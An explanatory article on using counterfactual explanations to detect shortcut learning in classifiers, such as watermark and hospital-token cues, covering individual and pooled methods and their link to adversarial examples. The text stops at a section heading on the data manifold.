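# Counterfactual explanations as a test for shortcuts in large learned models

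## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what is a shortcut?

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of how an input would have had to differ for a computer model to return a different output. The model, usually trained on past examples, takes in a description of a case, such as an applicant's income and debts or the pixels of a photograph, and returns a score or a class. The idea took its present form in 2017 as a way to explain individual decisions to the people they affected. Researchers have since also used it to check whether a model has learned its task or only something that happens to accompany the task in its training data.

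The standard example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). A bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that the same person would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. In general, a counterfactual explanation gives the values of certain variables that led a model to return score p, and other values that would have led it to return score p′ if everything else had stayed constant. The altered input, here the same applicant with an income of £45,000, is the counterfactual. Many alterations would change the decision (an income of £2 million would presumably also get the loan), so Wachter and colleagues add that an ideal counterfactual changes the values as little as possible.

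That last demand comes from philosophy, where "counterfactual" is used for conditionals about hypothetical possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of Suzy, who throws a rock at a window: if she hadn't thrown it, the window wouldn't have shattered. This can be true even though there are possible worlds in which Suzy keeps her rock and a hailstone breaks the window. On David Lewis's account, as described in the encyclopedia's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true when some world with both A and C is more similar to the actual world than any world with A but without C. The hailstone world differs more from the actual world than one in which Suzy keeps her rock and the window stays intact, so it doesn't make the sentence false.

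Wachter and colleagues kept the phrase "closest possible world", but they use "world" to mean a row of input values and measure closeness with a formula. They also pointed out that counterfactual explanations describe only what the decision-maker believes. In their example, a man trusts a woman because she is a Capricorn. It is true that he wouldn't have trusted her had she been a Leo, whether or not astrology works. Similarly, the loan explanation is a fact about the bank's model and doesn't show whether higher earners repay more often. If a model's output depends on something silly, its counterfactual explanations can still be correct, and they ought to include that dependence.

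### How the search works

Training a model means holding the data fixed and adjusting the model's internal numbers, its weights, until the outputs fit. Wachter and colleagues turn this around: they hold the weights fixed and adjust the input. The search looks for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ the candidate counterfactual, f(x′) the model's output for the candidate, and y′ the desired output. The squared term is the miss, which is zero when the candidate gets exactly the desired output. The term d(x, x′) is the distance between the candidate and the original. The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily the miss counts relative to distance. If λ is tiny, the best candidate is the original input, unchanged. If λ is huge, the miss far outweighs the distance. Taking the maximum over λ rules out any candidate that misses the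 target, because raising λ makes the total for that candidate arbitrarily large. The formula then selects the candidate nearest to the original from those that hit the target.

The software first sets x′ to random values. It uses the gradient to find the direction in which a small change to x′ lowers the total fastest, takes a step in that direction, and repeats until the steps stop helping. Then it raises λ and solves again, repeating this until the output is close enough to y′. Because this search can get stuck in a local minimum (a point where every small step makes things worse although a better solution exists further away), Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starts and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations. Wachter and colleagues used Adam, a standard step rule for training neural networks, but found that any rule able to train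 the model could also find the counterfactuals.

The choice of distance matters much more. Their suggestion is

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

which adds up the absolute change in each feature k (the "L1" or Manhattan distance) after dividing it by that feature's median absolute deviation. To get the MAD, take the feature's median over the dataset, measure how far each data point lies from it, and take the median of those gaps. Dividing by it puts pounds and years on a common scale, so that a feature which varies wildly from person to person can move a long way at little cost. A few extreme cases barely affect it, which is the advantage over the more usual standard deviation.

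The L1 distance keeps the number of changed features small, as an invented credit model shows. The model gives two points for every £1,000 of income and one point for every year in the current job, and an applicant is 30 points short. If the MAD is £10,000 for income and four years for time in the job, each point gained through income adds 0.05 to the distance, and each point gained through time in the job adds 0.25. Under L1 these amounts stay the same however large the change, so the smallest distance comes from changing income alone, by £15,000. With squared differences, the first small change in any feature adds very little distance and each further change adds more, so the smallest distance comes from changing both features. The answer becomes roughly £14,400 more income and fourteen extra months in the job. For linear models like this one, Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *On the computation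 of counterfactual explanations*, show that the L1 version reduces to a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly. Wachter and colleagues found the same contrast with a small neural network on law-school data, where the L1 distance left students' earlier grades unchanged and the squared distances did not.

The 2017 method, still used as a baseline, can behave differently in practice than in theory. In *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), it changed the prediction in 59 of 60 cases but altered a great many features. This is probably because gradient steps seldom return a feature to exactly its original value, so small changes accumulate across features.

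### Validity, minimality and the decision boundary

Whether a counterfactual is good evidence depends on two properties, validity and minimality. A counterfactual is valid if the altered input changes the model's output when someone reruns the model on it. Benchmarks such as *CEL* (2026) report validity as a success rate over many inputs. A counterfactual is minimal if it makes the smallest change, under a stated distance, that alters the output. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers score explanations, splits minimality into the size of the change and the number of features it touches, and notes that the choice of distance has a large effect on the results.

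Neither closeness nor validity means much alone. In the breast-cancer comparison, a popular generator called DiCE scored best on closeness, but only a third of its counterfactuals were valid. The invalid ones were close to the original inputs because DiCE had changed almost nothing.

Every possible input can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The model divides that space into regions, one for each class, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the prediction switches from one class to another. A minimal counterfactual lies on the boundary or just beyond it, at the point nearest the original input under the chosen distance. The size of the change therefore depends on where the input started, and a point near the boundary should need less movement than one deep inside its region (*A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, 2026). A small change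 may mean that the model is very sensitive to the altered feature, or only that the input was already close to the boundary.

### Made for the applicant, not the auditor

Wachter and colleagues wrote in response to the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, and an argument over whether it gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They wanted the person affected to understand the decision, have grounds for contesting it, and know what to change to get a better result next time. They were not trying to inspect the model, and none of these aims requires describing its internals. This is an advantage because a loan applicant can't make sense of a network's millions of interacting weights, and companies would rather not publish them.

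That purpose still matters. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025) ruled on an Austrian case in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result, and that handing over the algorithm would not be enough.

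Researchers only later used counterfactual explanations to find shortcuts. For the related task of detecting systematic bias, the method's inventors expected large-scale statistics to work better than explanations of individual decisions, but they accepted that a counterfactual can be evidence of dependence. If the nearest counterfactual changes a person's race, then the model's treatment of that person depends on race, because if the change had been unnecessary, the same counterfactual without it would have been closer and the search should have returned that one. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the dependencies behind a decision. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), the vast majority of work on the subject still concerns individual cases and not whole models.

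### Two shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularized the term and uses it for the decision rule as well as the cue. A model may not use a shortcut that is present in its training data. Shortcut reliance means that the model's output changes when the shortcut is added or removed and everything else is held fixed.

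The best-known example involves horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers long used to compare image classifiers. The organizers had collected the photographs automatically from Flickr. As *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) recounts, many of the horse pictures carried a copyright watermark that neither the organizers nor the contestants noticed for years. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found the watermark on about a fifth of the horse pictures. They compared a deep neural network with an older classifier based on Fisher vectors, using heatmaps of the pixels that contributed most to each decision. The heatmaps highlighted the corner with the watermark for the Fisher vector classifier, and the horse and rider for the neural network.

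They then removed the watermark from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector model no longer recognized a horse, but the neural network's answer did not change. When they pasted the watermark onto a photograph of a sports car, the Fisher vector model classified it as a horse. Together, the removal and insertion tests are very direct evidence that the Fisher vector model relied on a shortcut, at least for the images shown.

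The hospital case is messier. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two sources: Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. The hospital was therefore a strong predictor of the label. A separate network, trained only to identify the hospital, was right more than 99.9% of the time on images from these two, and its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Zech and colleagues also resampled the data to vary only the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals. They found that a wider gap between the rates improved the pneumonia network's scores on images from those hospitals, with no similar gain at a third. They did not show that this network used the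 token, though later accounts tend to say it did.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) made the missing edit for a different disease. They swapped the laterality markers, the small labels that show left and right, between COVID-positive and COVID-negative X-rays. Adding the marker style more common among the positives raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. This control matters because any clumsy edit might slightly change a network's output.

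### Why test accuracy does not give a shortcut away

Developers usually check a model by measuring its accuracy on test data that it has not seen in training. But they normally make the test set by splitting one collection at random, so any quirk in the training data also appears in the test data. In a small demonstration by Geirhos and colleagues, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the training images, and moons at the top left or bottom right. One could sort these images by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position, and each rule would score perfectly on a test set with the same layout. The network they trained used position, and its score fell to chance once stars and moons could appear anywhere.

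The real cases show the same pattern. For the horse category, Lapuschkin and colleagues report average precision, a score out of 100 for ranking horse pictures above the rest. The model that used the watermark scored 80.45 and the one that ignored it scored 81.60, so the scores alone give no reason to suspect the shortcut. For the pneumonia network, Zech and colleagues used the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861 at the two training hospitals.

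Testing on data from elsewhere can expose shortcuts, but it can also miss them. The networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained lost half their performance on outside data, and some of the remaining performance may still have come from shortcuts, because cues such as the patient's position in the frame carried over to that data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, still describe validation and test sets that share the training data's false cues and so overstate how well a model will generalize. They list counterfactual generators among the tools for uncovering what a model relies on.

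Shortcut reliance and counterfactual explanations are defined in nearly the same way, as a change in the output when something in the input changes and the rest stays constant. To run a removal test, however, somebody must first suspect the watermark. In a counterfactual search, the investigator picks only the desired output and the search returns the cue, which makes it useful for finding a mark that went unnoticed for years.

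Each counterfactual concerns one input and reveals only some of what the output depends on. In photographs, as Wachter and colleagues warned, the nearest counterfactual can look almost identical to the original. Suppose a researcher computes counterfactuals for 10,000 horse pictures and the lower left corner changes in 2,000 of them. When are many such small changes enough evidence that the model relies on a cue in that corner?

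## How are many counterfactuals combined into a claim about the whole model?

Wachter and colleagues trusted statistics more than individual explanations to uncover systematic bias, but their law-school example shows how a set of explanations can begin to serve as statistical evidence. The network predicted students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, and they asked what would have to change for each of five students to get an average prediction. When they used a squared distance and limited race to its two recorded values, the counterfactuals changed both black students to white and left the race of the three white students unchanged. Taken together, these individual results look like a bias in the model.

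How strong the pattern looks depends on how one reports it. One can say that the counterfactuals changed race for two students in five, or that they changed it for every black student and no white ones. Anyone who pools counterfactuals has to decide what to count and what to divide by, and the second choice matters at least as much as the first.

### Counting flips by name

In a table of loan applicants, income is in the same column on every row, so it is easy to count how many counterfactuals change it. Photographs have no such columns, since the same pixel may show grass in one picture and a horse's ear in the next. Averaging heatmaps over many pictures doesn't help with a watermark that appears in a different corner each time, because the average spreads the signal over all four corners.

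Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, count by name instead of by position. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A segmentation model divides the image into regions and names each one, for example "rock", "tree" or "person".
2. An edit function alters one region and leaves the rest alone. It may blur the region, shift its color, or have an image generator paint something else there (infill).
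3. The classifier under test classifies the edited image.
4. If the predicted class has changed, the program records a flip under the region's name.

The program repeats this for every region of every image. The count for a name l is

CoF(l) = Σₓ Σⱼ 1[name(Sₓⱼ) = l and g(iₓ, Sₓⱼ) ≠ cₓ]

where iₓ is image number x, Sₓⱼ is its j-th region, cₓ is the class that the model first predicted, and g(iₓ, Sₓⱼ) is the class it predicts once the program has edited that region. The bracket counts as 1 if both conditions hold and as 0 otherwise. If 300 images contain a rock and editing it changes the prediction in 90 of them, CoF(rock) is 90.

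Every recorded flip is valid, because the program reruns the model after each edit. The flips are mostly no longer minimal, though. The program edits only one region at a time, but that region may be a fence post or a cliff that fills the frame, and it keeps every flip it finds, not just the smallest.

Hinns and Martens began with handwritten digits, giving each digit its own background color. The background accounted for 100% of the flips for every digit, but this means little because it was the only region in each image and would have accounted for all the flips, however many there were. The examples are better evidence, because when the edit changed a background to the next digit's color, the network's answer changed to that digit, for instance from 4 to 5.

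A harder test used photographs of six actions. The training images show each action mostly in one setting, such as climbing on rock walls and diving under water, and the test images show other settings. The network that Hinns and Martens trained got 99.43% of the training images right but only 21.41% of the test images. Always answering "diving" would have scored 24%, based on the class sizes in their later paper, *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025). They then blurred the regions of the training images one by one. For climbing, rock accounted for 46.2% of the flips, compared with 11.7% for tree, 6.7% for dirt and 6.3% for mountain.

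This is decent evidence that the network used the rock. The poor test accuracy also suggests this, although a network trained on fewer than 2,000 photographs may also have memorized many of them. The percentages don't show how many images flipped, but the smallest total that fits all the published figures is 223, including 103 from blurring the rock. Blurring the rock therefore probably changed the prediction in a little under a third of the 326 climbing pictures in the training set.

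The other five classes look different. Hinns and Martens report that the leading names for racing are car (49 flips), motorcycle (24) and truck (18), and for throwing, person (85). The training pictures tie these actions to roads and playing fields, but neither setting leads the counts. For diving, blurring the water changed two predictions in a class of 520 images. The network may not have needed the water, or the blurred water may still have been recognizable as water, and the count would be the same either way.

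For the boat test, Hinns and Martens used ResNet-50, a standard network already trained on ImageNet photographs, and had an image generator replace the water around rowing boats with grass. The prediction changed for 68.8% of the regions named "river" and 71.5% of those named "sea". These rates are high, but the network chooses among 1,000 classes (in one example the prediction changed from boat to tub), and Hinns and Martens report no comparison edit, such as replacing the water with different water. In at least one picture, the generator changed more than the water, altering the faces of the people on board and adding text on top of the grass.

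### One watermark, three percentages

In the horse and zebra test, Hinns and Martens planted the shortcut themselves by adding watermarks to 10% of the horse pictures, or 5% of all training images. The network they trained to tell horses from zebras was right about 95% of the time on both training and test images. Their general segmentation model has 133 labels, none of which is "watermark", so they added a second model set to detect watermarks. The test therefore measures whether the method can confirm a suspected shortcut, but doesn't show that it would reveal the shortcut to someone who didn't already suspect it.

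Removing the watermark changed the prediction in 1.2% of all training images. That put it seventh, behind tree (5.3%), grass (4.6%), horse (2.9%), person (2.3%), sky (2.1%) and fence (2.0%). Among the images where the segmentation model had detected a watermark, removing it changed the prediction in 24.5%, the highest rate for any name. Dividing 1.2 by 24.5 shows that the segmentation model detected watermarks in 4.9% of all images, which is about the share that actually had one. The same division for trees gives about a third of all images, so trees ranked first overall because they were detected in many more images, even though removing them changed the prediction in a smaller share of those images.

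For climbing, Hinns and Martens used yet another divisor, the total number of flips. They don't report the watermark's share of all flips, but it is at most about 6%, because the seven names above add up to 20.4 flips per 100 images and the watermark contributes 1.2 of those.

| Flips divided by | Watermark | What else moves the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 1.2% | How common watermarks are |
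| All flips | At most about 6% | How common watermarks are, and how easily other regions flip the prediction |
| Images with a detected watermark | 24.5% | Errors in detecting watermarks |

Of these, only the last measures reliance on the shortcut, because it leaves out images that have no watermark to remove. The share of all images still helps in judging how many predictions a shortcut affects. The share of flips is the hardest to interpret. Rock could rise from 46% to 90% of the climbing flips just because the network had stopped reacting to trees and dirt, even if it treated rock the same as before.

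Suppose the counterfactuals for 10,000 horse pictures change the lower left corner in 2,000 cases. How strongly this suggests a shortcut depends on how many of the pictures have a mark in that corner. If only those 2,000 do, the counterfactual removes the mark every time there is one, and the case for a shortcut is strong. If all 10,000 do, the corner changes in only 20% of the marked pictures, which may be no more often than any other corner changes.

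### Sampling error and a baseline

Hinns and Martens list rates only for names that occur in at least 20 images, which is still very few. If an edit changes the prediction in a share p of n images, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For 5 flips in 20 images, p is 0.25 and the standard error is 0.097. The usual 95% range, about two standard errors either way, is 6% to 44%. An exact calculation, which is better for such small counts, gives 9% to 49%.

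This matters because the watermark's rate is hardly higher than those of the next three names: banner (23.8%), rock (21.7%) and sand (21.2%). The banner's rate is what 5 flips in 21 images would give, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 8% to 47%. Hinns and Martens don't say how many images had a detected watermark, but even with 100 such images, the watermark's interval would be about 16% to 33%, which includes the other three rates. An auditor who didn't know that the watermark was the planted cue couldn't have picked it from this list with any confidence. Rare names also tend to collect at the top of such lists, because their rates vary most by chance.

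In a version of the test with watermarks in a quarter of the images, Hinns and Martens also split the watermark flips by corner. The bottom left had 29.6% of the flips, the top left 25.9%, and each right-hand corner 22.2%. They call the difference very small but say the slight skew to the left deserves more analysis. The percentages fit 8, 7, 6 and 6 flips out of 27, which puts 15 on the left and 12 on the right. A fair coin tossed 27 times splits at least that unevenly about 70% of the time, so the skew doesn't need more analysis.

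More images would narrow these ranges, but they wouldn't show how often predictions change under an edit that shouldn't matter. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) gives an idea of that baseline. It tests classifiers for effusion (fluid around the lungs) trained on data in which the disease is correlated with the view from which the X-ray was taken. A generator redraws each X-ray from the other view, and the score is how often the prediction changes. The rate was 0.593 under the strongest bias. Adding redrawn X-rays to the training data reduced it to 0.115, near the level for a classifier trained on unbiased data. So even a classifier with no reason to use the view seems to change its prediction about one time in ten, and the evidence of reliance is the gap between that rate and 0.593.

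### Are the flips "always faithful"?

Hinns and Martens argue that their counterfactuals are always correct and "always faithful", because they are defined by a change in the model's prediction. This is true of the edited image, which the network does put in another class. But a CoF table is used to support a claim about rock. Blurring a rock removes its texture and also adds a large smooth patch of a kind that the training photographs seldom contain, and either change could have altered the prediction.

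The resulting errors can overstate or understate how much the network relies on a region. Hinns and Martens point out that blurring fur can alter an image a great deal, while blurring snow or still water may do very little. A rough-textured region can therefore produce more flips than a smooth one even if the network relies on them equally. Infill avoids the smooth patch that blurring leaves, but it adds new content from the generator. Hinns and Martens found infill failures difficult to detect automatically, though the failures were smaller when the region was small and the generator had no prompt. In the horse and zebra test, they used infill for the watermarks and blur for everything else, so the ranking of watermark over banner, rock and sand reflects differences between the edits as well as between the regions. The ranking also doesn't correct for size, and a cliff behind a climber takes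 up far more of the picture than a fence.

Adding a control to the CoF table, such as a row for random patches of the same size like the ones DeGrave and colleagues swapped on their X-rays, would address much of this. Three in four watermark removals changed nothing, perhaps because the horse itself was enough for the network to give the same answer. The table could avoid that problem by also including an insertion test, which pastes the watermark onto images of zebras.

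In the 2025 paper, Hinns and Martens themselves list several limits of CoF tables. Some images yield no counterfactual, reclassifying every edited image is slow, and simple edits such as blurring often work poorly with modern large image models. They replace the counterfactuals with heatmaps, averaged by region name. They must again choose what to divide by, because they can average either over the images that contain a region or over all images, with zeros for those that don't.

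Hinns and Martens tested the new method on images of zebras, some of which had watermarks. The watermark ranked high in the heatmaps once 15% of the zebra training images had one, but accuracy on marked and unmarked test images stayed similar until the share passed 25%. They conclude that heatmaps reveal the shortcut before accuracy does. That may be right, but if marking the test images hardly altered accuracy, it probably changed few predictions, and reliance here means a change in the prediction. A counterfactual test on the same networks would have determined whether they relied on the watermark.

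### Rules for groups of people

Another family of methods grew out of the original concern with refused applicants. These methods are meant to give a short summary of what would get many people accepted, called recourse, in the hope that the summary will also expose bias. The three described next, AReS, GLOBE-CE and GLANCE, were tested only on tabular data in the papers that introduced them, mostly data about credit and criminal justice.

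Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, summarize counterfactuals as rules. Each rule in their method, AReS, has three parts: a subgroup, a current state and a changed state. An example is "if sex is male: if salary is below $50,000, then salary above $50,000". The software first looks for combinations of values that occur often in the data, after sorting continuous features such as income into bins. It combines these into candidate rules, then searches for the set of rules R that makes the following sum as large as possible:

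λ₁f₁(R) + λ₂f₂(R) + λ₃f₃(R) + λ₄f₄(R)

The term f₁ falls as more of the prescribed changes fail to alter the decision, and f₂ is the number of refused people whom the rules cover. The term f₃ favors features that are easy to change, and f₄ favors small changes. The weights λ set how much each term counts. In the experiments, a summary could have at most 20 rules, seven conditions per rule and ten subgroups overall.

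Such a rule would expose a shortcut that has its own column in the data. If a table of patients included a hospital code, and changing only that code turned "pneumonia" into "no pneumonia" for most of them, the rule would clearly show that the model relied on the code. But AReS favors changes that people can make, and patients can't change where an X-ray was taken, so an auditor would need to lower the difficulty assigned to changing the hospital code.

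The search for common combinations can also exclude a rare cue before the model is queried. Rawal and Lakkaraju kept combinations found in at least 1% of the rows. Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2022), in *Global Counterfactual Explanations*, tried a threshold of 22% on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants and still got 119,708 candidate rules. A cue in 5% of the rows, like the watermark, would pass the 1% threshold but not the 22% one. However, the search is slow at low thresholds. On a dataset of home-equity credit applications, the original method needed over 18 hours to reach an accuracy that Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni's faster version reached in five minutes.

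Rawal and Lakkaraju also tested whether people could find a bias with these summaries. They built a model that required people of one race to change twice as many features as others, and showed 21 participants either AReS rules or averages of individual explanations. Of those who saw the rules, 90% noticed a bias, compared with 20% of those who saw the averages. This comparison favors AReS, because the biased model was a set of rules in the same form that AReS produces. With a small neural network, 88.9% and 44.4% noticed a bias, and with logistic regression, a simple linear model, 88.9% of both groups did. They warn that AReS can hide real biases and report biases that don't exist, and they recommend using it to decide where to look further.

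### One direction, or a few actions

A rule prescribes the same change for everyone it covers. If that change is large enough for the people furthest from the decision boundary, it is needlessly large for everybody else. Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, keep the direction of the change fixed and let its size vary:

x′ = x + kδ

Here x is a refused applicant, δ (delta) is a direction shared by the whole group, such as "more income and less debt, in this proportion", and k is the size of the step. The software draws many random directions of equal size and keeps the one that changes the most decisions. It then tries up to 1,000 values of k for each applicant and records the smallest that changes the decision. The output is the shared direction and a list of step sizes, which show how far each applicant is from acceptance in that direction.

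On the home-equity data, a single direction changed 93% of a neural network's refusals in about five seconds, while AReS changed 5.4% in almost three hours. In an example from the German loan data, moving applicants to one particular account status changed 81.2% of the refusals. This would be expected if the model depended heavily on that column, but the percentage would be the same whether account status is really related to credit risk or only happens to correlate with it in this dataset, so someone who knows about lending has to decide which is the case.

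Ley and colleagues also ran a user study in which leaving out the share of people to whom each rule applied misled participants. They built a model whose rules were stricter for women. But among the refused applicants, 90% of the women needed a change that cost only 1 unit, while 90% of the men needed one that cost 2, so getting accepted was harder for men on average. Of the eight participants who saw AReS rules, which left out this share, seven reported a bias and none described it correctly. Of the eight who saw GLOBE-CE's output, which included it, seven described the bias correctly.

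Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2024), in *GLANCE*, look for a handful of fixed changes, or actions, that together work for nearly everyone. They score a set of actions C by its effectiveness:

eff(C) = (refused people for whom at least one action in C changes the decision) / (all refused people)

They also want the average effort to be low, counting each person's easiest successful action. One of their two algorithms first sorts the refused people into many small clusters and generates several candidate actions for the center of each. It then repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, measuring closeness by adding the distance between their centers to the distance between their average actions. When the permitted number of clusters is left, it picks the action in each that changes the most decisions. With four actions, this algorithm changed at least 95% of refusals on average for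 each of 15 combinations of dataset and model.

Pooling counterfactuals in this way weakens the evidence they give about shortcuts. A change of race in one person's nearest counterfactual is evidence that the model depends on race only because the change is the smallest that works for that person. A change shared by many people often isn't the smallest for each of them. Kavouras and colleagues give an example with two people in which the best single action for both is not the best for either. An action or direction shared by thousands may therefore include a change of race that most of them didn't need. To find out, an auditor would have to remove each part of the change in turn and rerun the model.

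These methods also favor changes that work for as many inputs as possible. This makes a rare cue harder to find by removing it, because removing a watermark can affect only the few pictures that have one. Adding a watermark to pictures of zebras, however, might make the model classify nearly all of them as horses. An auditor should therefore run the search in both directions, although someone who only wants to help refused applicants has no reason to. In photographs, a fixed direction in pixel space alters the same pixels in every picture, so it could capture a mark that always sits in one corner but not one whose position varies.

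### Averaging the attributes that changed

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, do work with photographs. They use a generator to produce a realistic counterfactual for each face in a set of celebrity pictures, then measure what changed. The dataset has 40 labels, such as lipstick and glasses, and for each label they use they train a separate model gₐ to predict attribute a from the image. The score of that attribute for one picture is

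φₐ(x, x′) = (gₐ(x′) − gₐ(x)) / rangeₐ

where rangeₐ is the span of values the attribute can take, which is 1 for a yes-or-no label. To describe the classifier as a whole, they average over n pictures:

ψₐ = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ φₐ(xᵢ, xᵢ′)

The sign sᵢ is +1 if the counterfactual raises the classifier's output and −1 if it lowers the output. Without the sign, changes in lipstick would average to zero if lipstick appeared in half of the counterfactuals and disappeared in the other half.

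Goldwasser and Hooker used 100 counterfactuals per classifier and found that makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows were associated with predictions of youth, attractiveness and femininity. This gives a list of possible shortcuts quickly, without anyone having to look through hundreds of faces. But the scores measure changes in the edited pictures, and several attributes usually change in the same picture. If the generator tends to add lipstick whenever it adds makeup, both get high scores even if the classifier responds to only one. Each score is also an average over all the pictures, so a cue that disappears completely from 5 pictures in 100 scores 0.05, less than an attribute that shifts by 0.1 in every picture.

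An attribute without a label gets no score. In one counterfactual for the gender classifier, the person's hair is visibly shorter, but the dataset has no label for hair length. The closest label is wavy hair, which is among the top scores, so someone who read only the scores would conclude that the classifier relies on whether hair is wavy.

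## Why can the smallest change to an image explain nothing?

Hinns and Martens chose in advance which regions of a photograph to edit, and Goldwasser and Hooker left the changes to an image generator. A simpler method would be to run the 2017 search on the pixels themselves to find the smallest change. Goldwasser and Hooker point out that this tends to return a picture that looks the same as the original but gets a very different prediction. Such pictures are adversarial examples, which researchers produce on purpose to attack image classifiers.

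### One problem under two names

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that they could make a network misclassify an image by adding a change that people hardly notice. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe how they searched for it. In slightly different notation, they looked for the image x′ that minimizes

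loss(x′) + μ‖x − x′‖²

The loss is small when the network gives x′ the label the attacker wants. The second term is the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, and μ (mu) sets its weight.

The counterfactual search minimizes λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). Dividing this by λ doesn't affect which x′ is best, and gives

(f(x′) − y′)² + (1/λ) d(x, x′)

This is the attacker's formula, with the squared error as the loss and μ = 1/λ. The remaining differences are choices within the same problem, such as which loss and distance to use and whether to keep pixel values within their normal range.

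Wachter and colleagues noted that DeepFool, an attack from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), looks for the smallest change that alters an image's class, and they called the result "a counterfactual by a different name". They saw two differences between such attacks and their own counterfactuals. Attackers mostly used distances that favor small changes to many pixels, and the altered images seemed to lie slightly outside the space of real images. They concluded that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for natural images until further research found a way to characterize those images. Their own experiments used tables with a handful of columns.

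### A watermark that the search never finds

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation of how an invisible change can have a large effect. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose someone changes each of n values by a tiny amount ε, always in the direction that raises the score. If the weights have an average size of m, the score rises by εmn. Having more input values increases this effect without making the change more visible, because visibility depends on ε.

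A hypothetical horse detector takes color photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Each photograph has 150,528 input values between 0 and 1, and each value has a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. A score above 0 means "horse". One photograph scores 5, but it has a bright watermark in the corner that raises 2,000 values from 0 to 1. These values all have positive weights, so the watermark adds 20 to the score. Without it, the photograph would score −15 and the model would no longer recognize a horse.

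There are many ways to bring the score down to 0 or below (assuming that the values have room to move):

| Change | Values changed | Change per value | New score | L1 distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift every value slightly | 150,528 | 0.0033 | 0 | 500 | 1.29 |
| Fade the watermark by a quarter | 2,000 | 0.25 | 0 | 500 | 11.2 |
| Change any 500 values completely | 500 | 1 | 0 | 500 | 22.4 |
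| Remove the watermark | 2,000 | 1 | −15 | 2,000 | 44.7 |

The L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared changes. As in the credit example, squaring favors small changes spread over many values, so the search returns the first row. A change of 0.0033 is less than one grey level (1/255, or about 0.0039), the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. Rounding every change up to a full grey level would still flip the prediction. The watermark fades by a third of one percent, like everything else in the picture, so the smallest change doesn't show that the prediction depends entirely on the watermark.

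The L1 distance that Wachter and colleagues recommended doesn't single out the watermark. Each unit of L1 distance lowers the score by 0.01 whichever value is changed, so the first three rows tie. Fading the watermark is now among the best answers, but so is changing any 500 values scattered across the picture.

Real networks show something close to this tie. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, fixed the total L1 change to ImageNet photographs at 20 and limited how far any single value could move. One attack fooled ResNet-50 on 89% of the images without the limit, and on 85% when no value could move by more than four grey levels. For ViT-B/16, a transformer, the rate rose from 63.5% to 67.3%. A tighter limit can't make more attacks possible, so the rise must come from imperfections in the search. So at the same L1 distance, concentrated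 and spread-out changes can succeed at nearly the same rate.

The linear model is still a simplification. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet, a deep network, with a change of about one grey level per value. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave less linearly in the direction of such an attack than in random directions, which contradicts Goodfellow's explanation of why the attack works. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis write that researchers still disagree about the mechanism. Their own suspicion is superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) presents evidence that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable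 but isn't necessary. An auditor doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because even in the invented detector, which is about as simple as an image model can be, the smallest change misses the one thing the answer depends on.

### The data manifold

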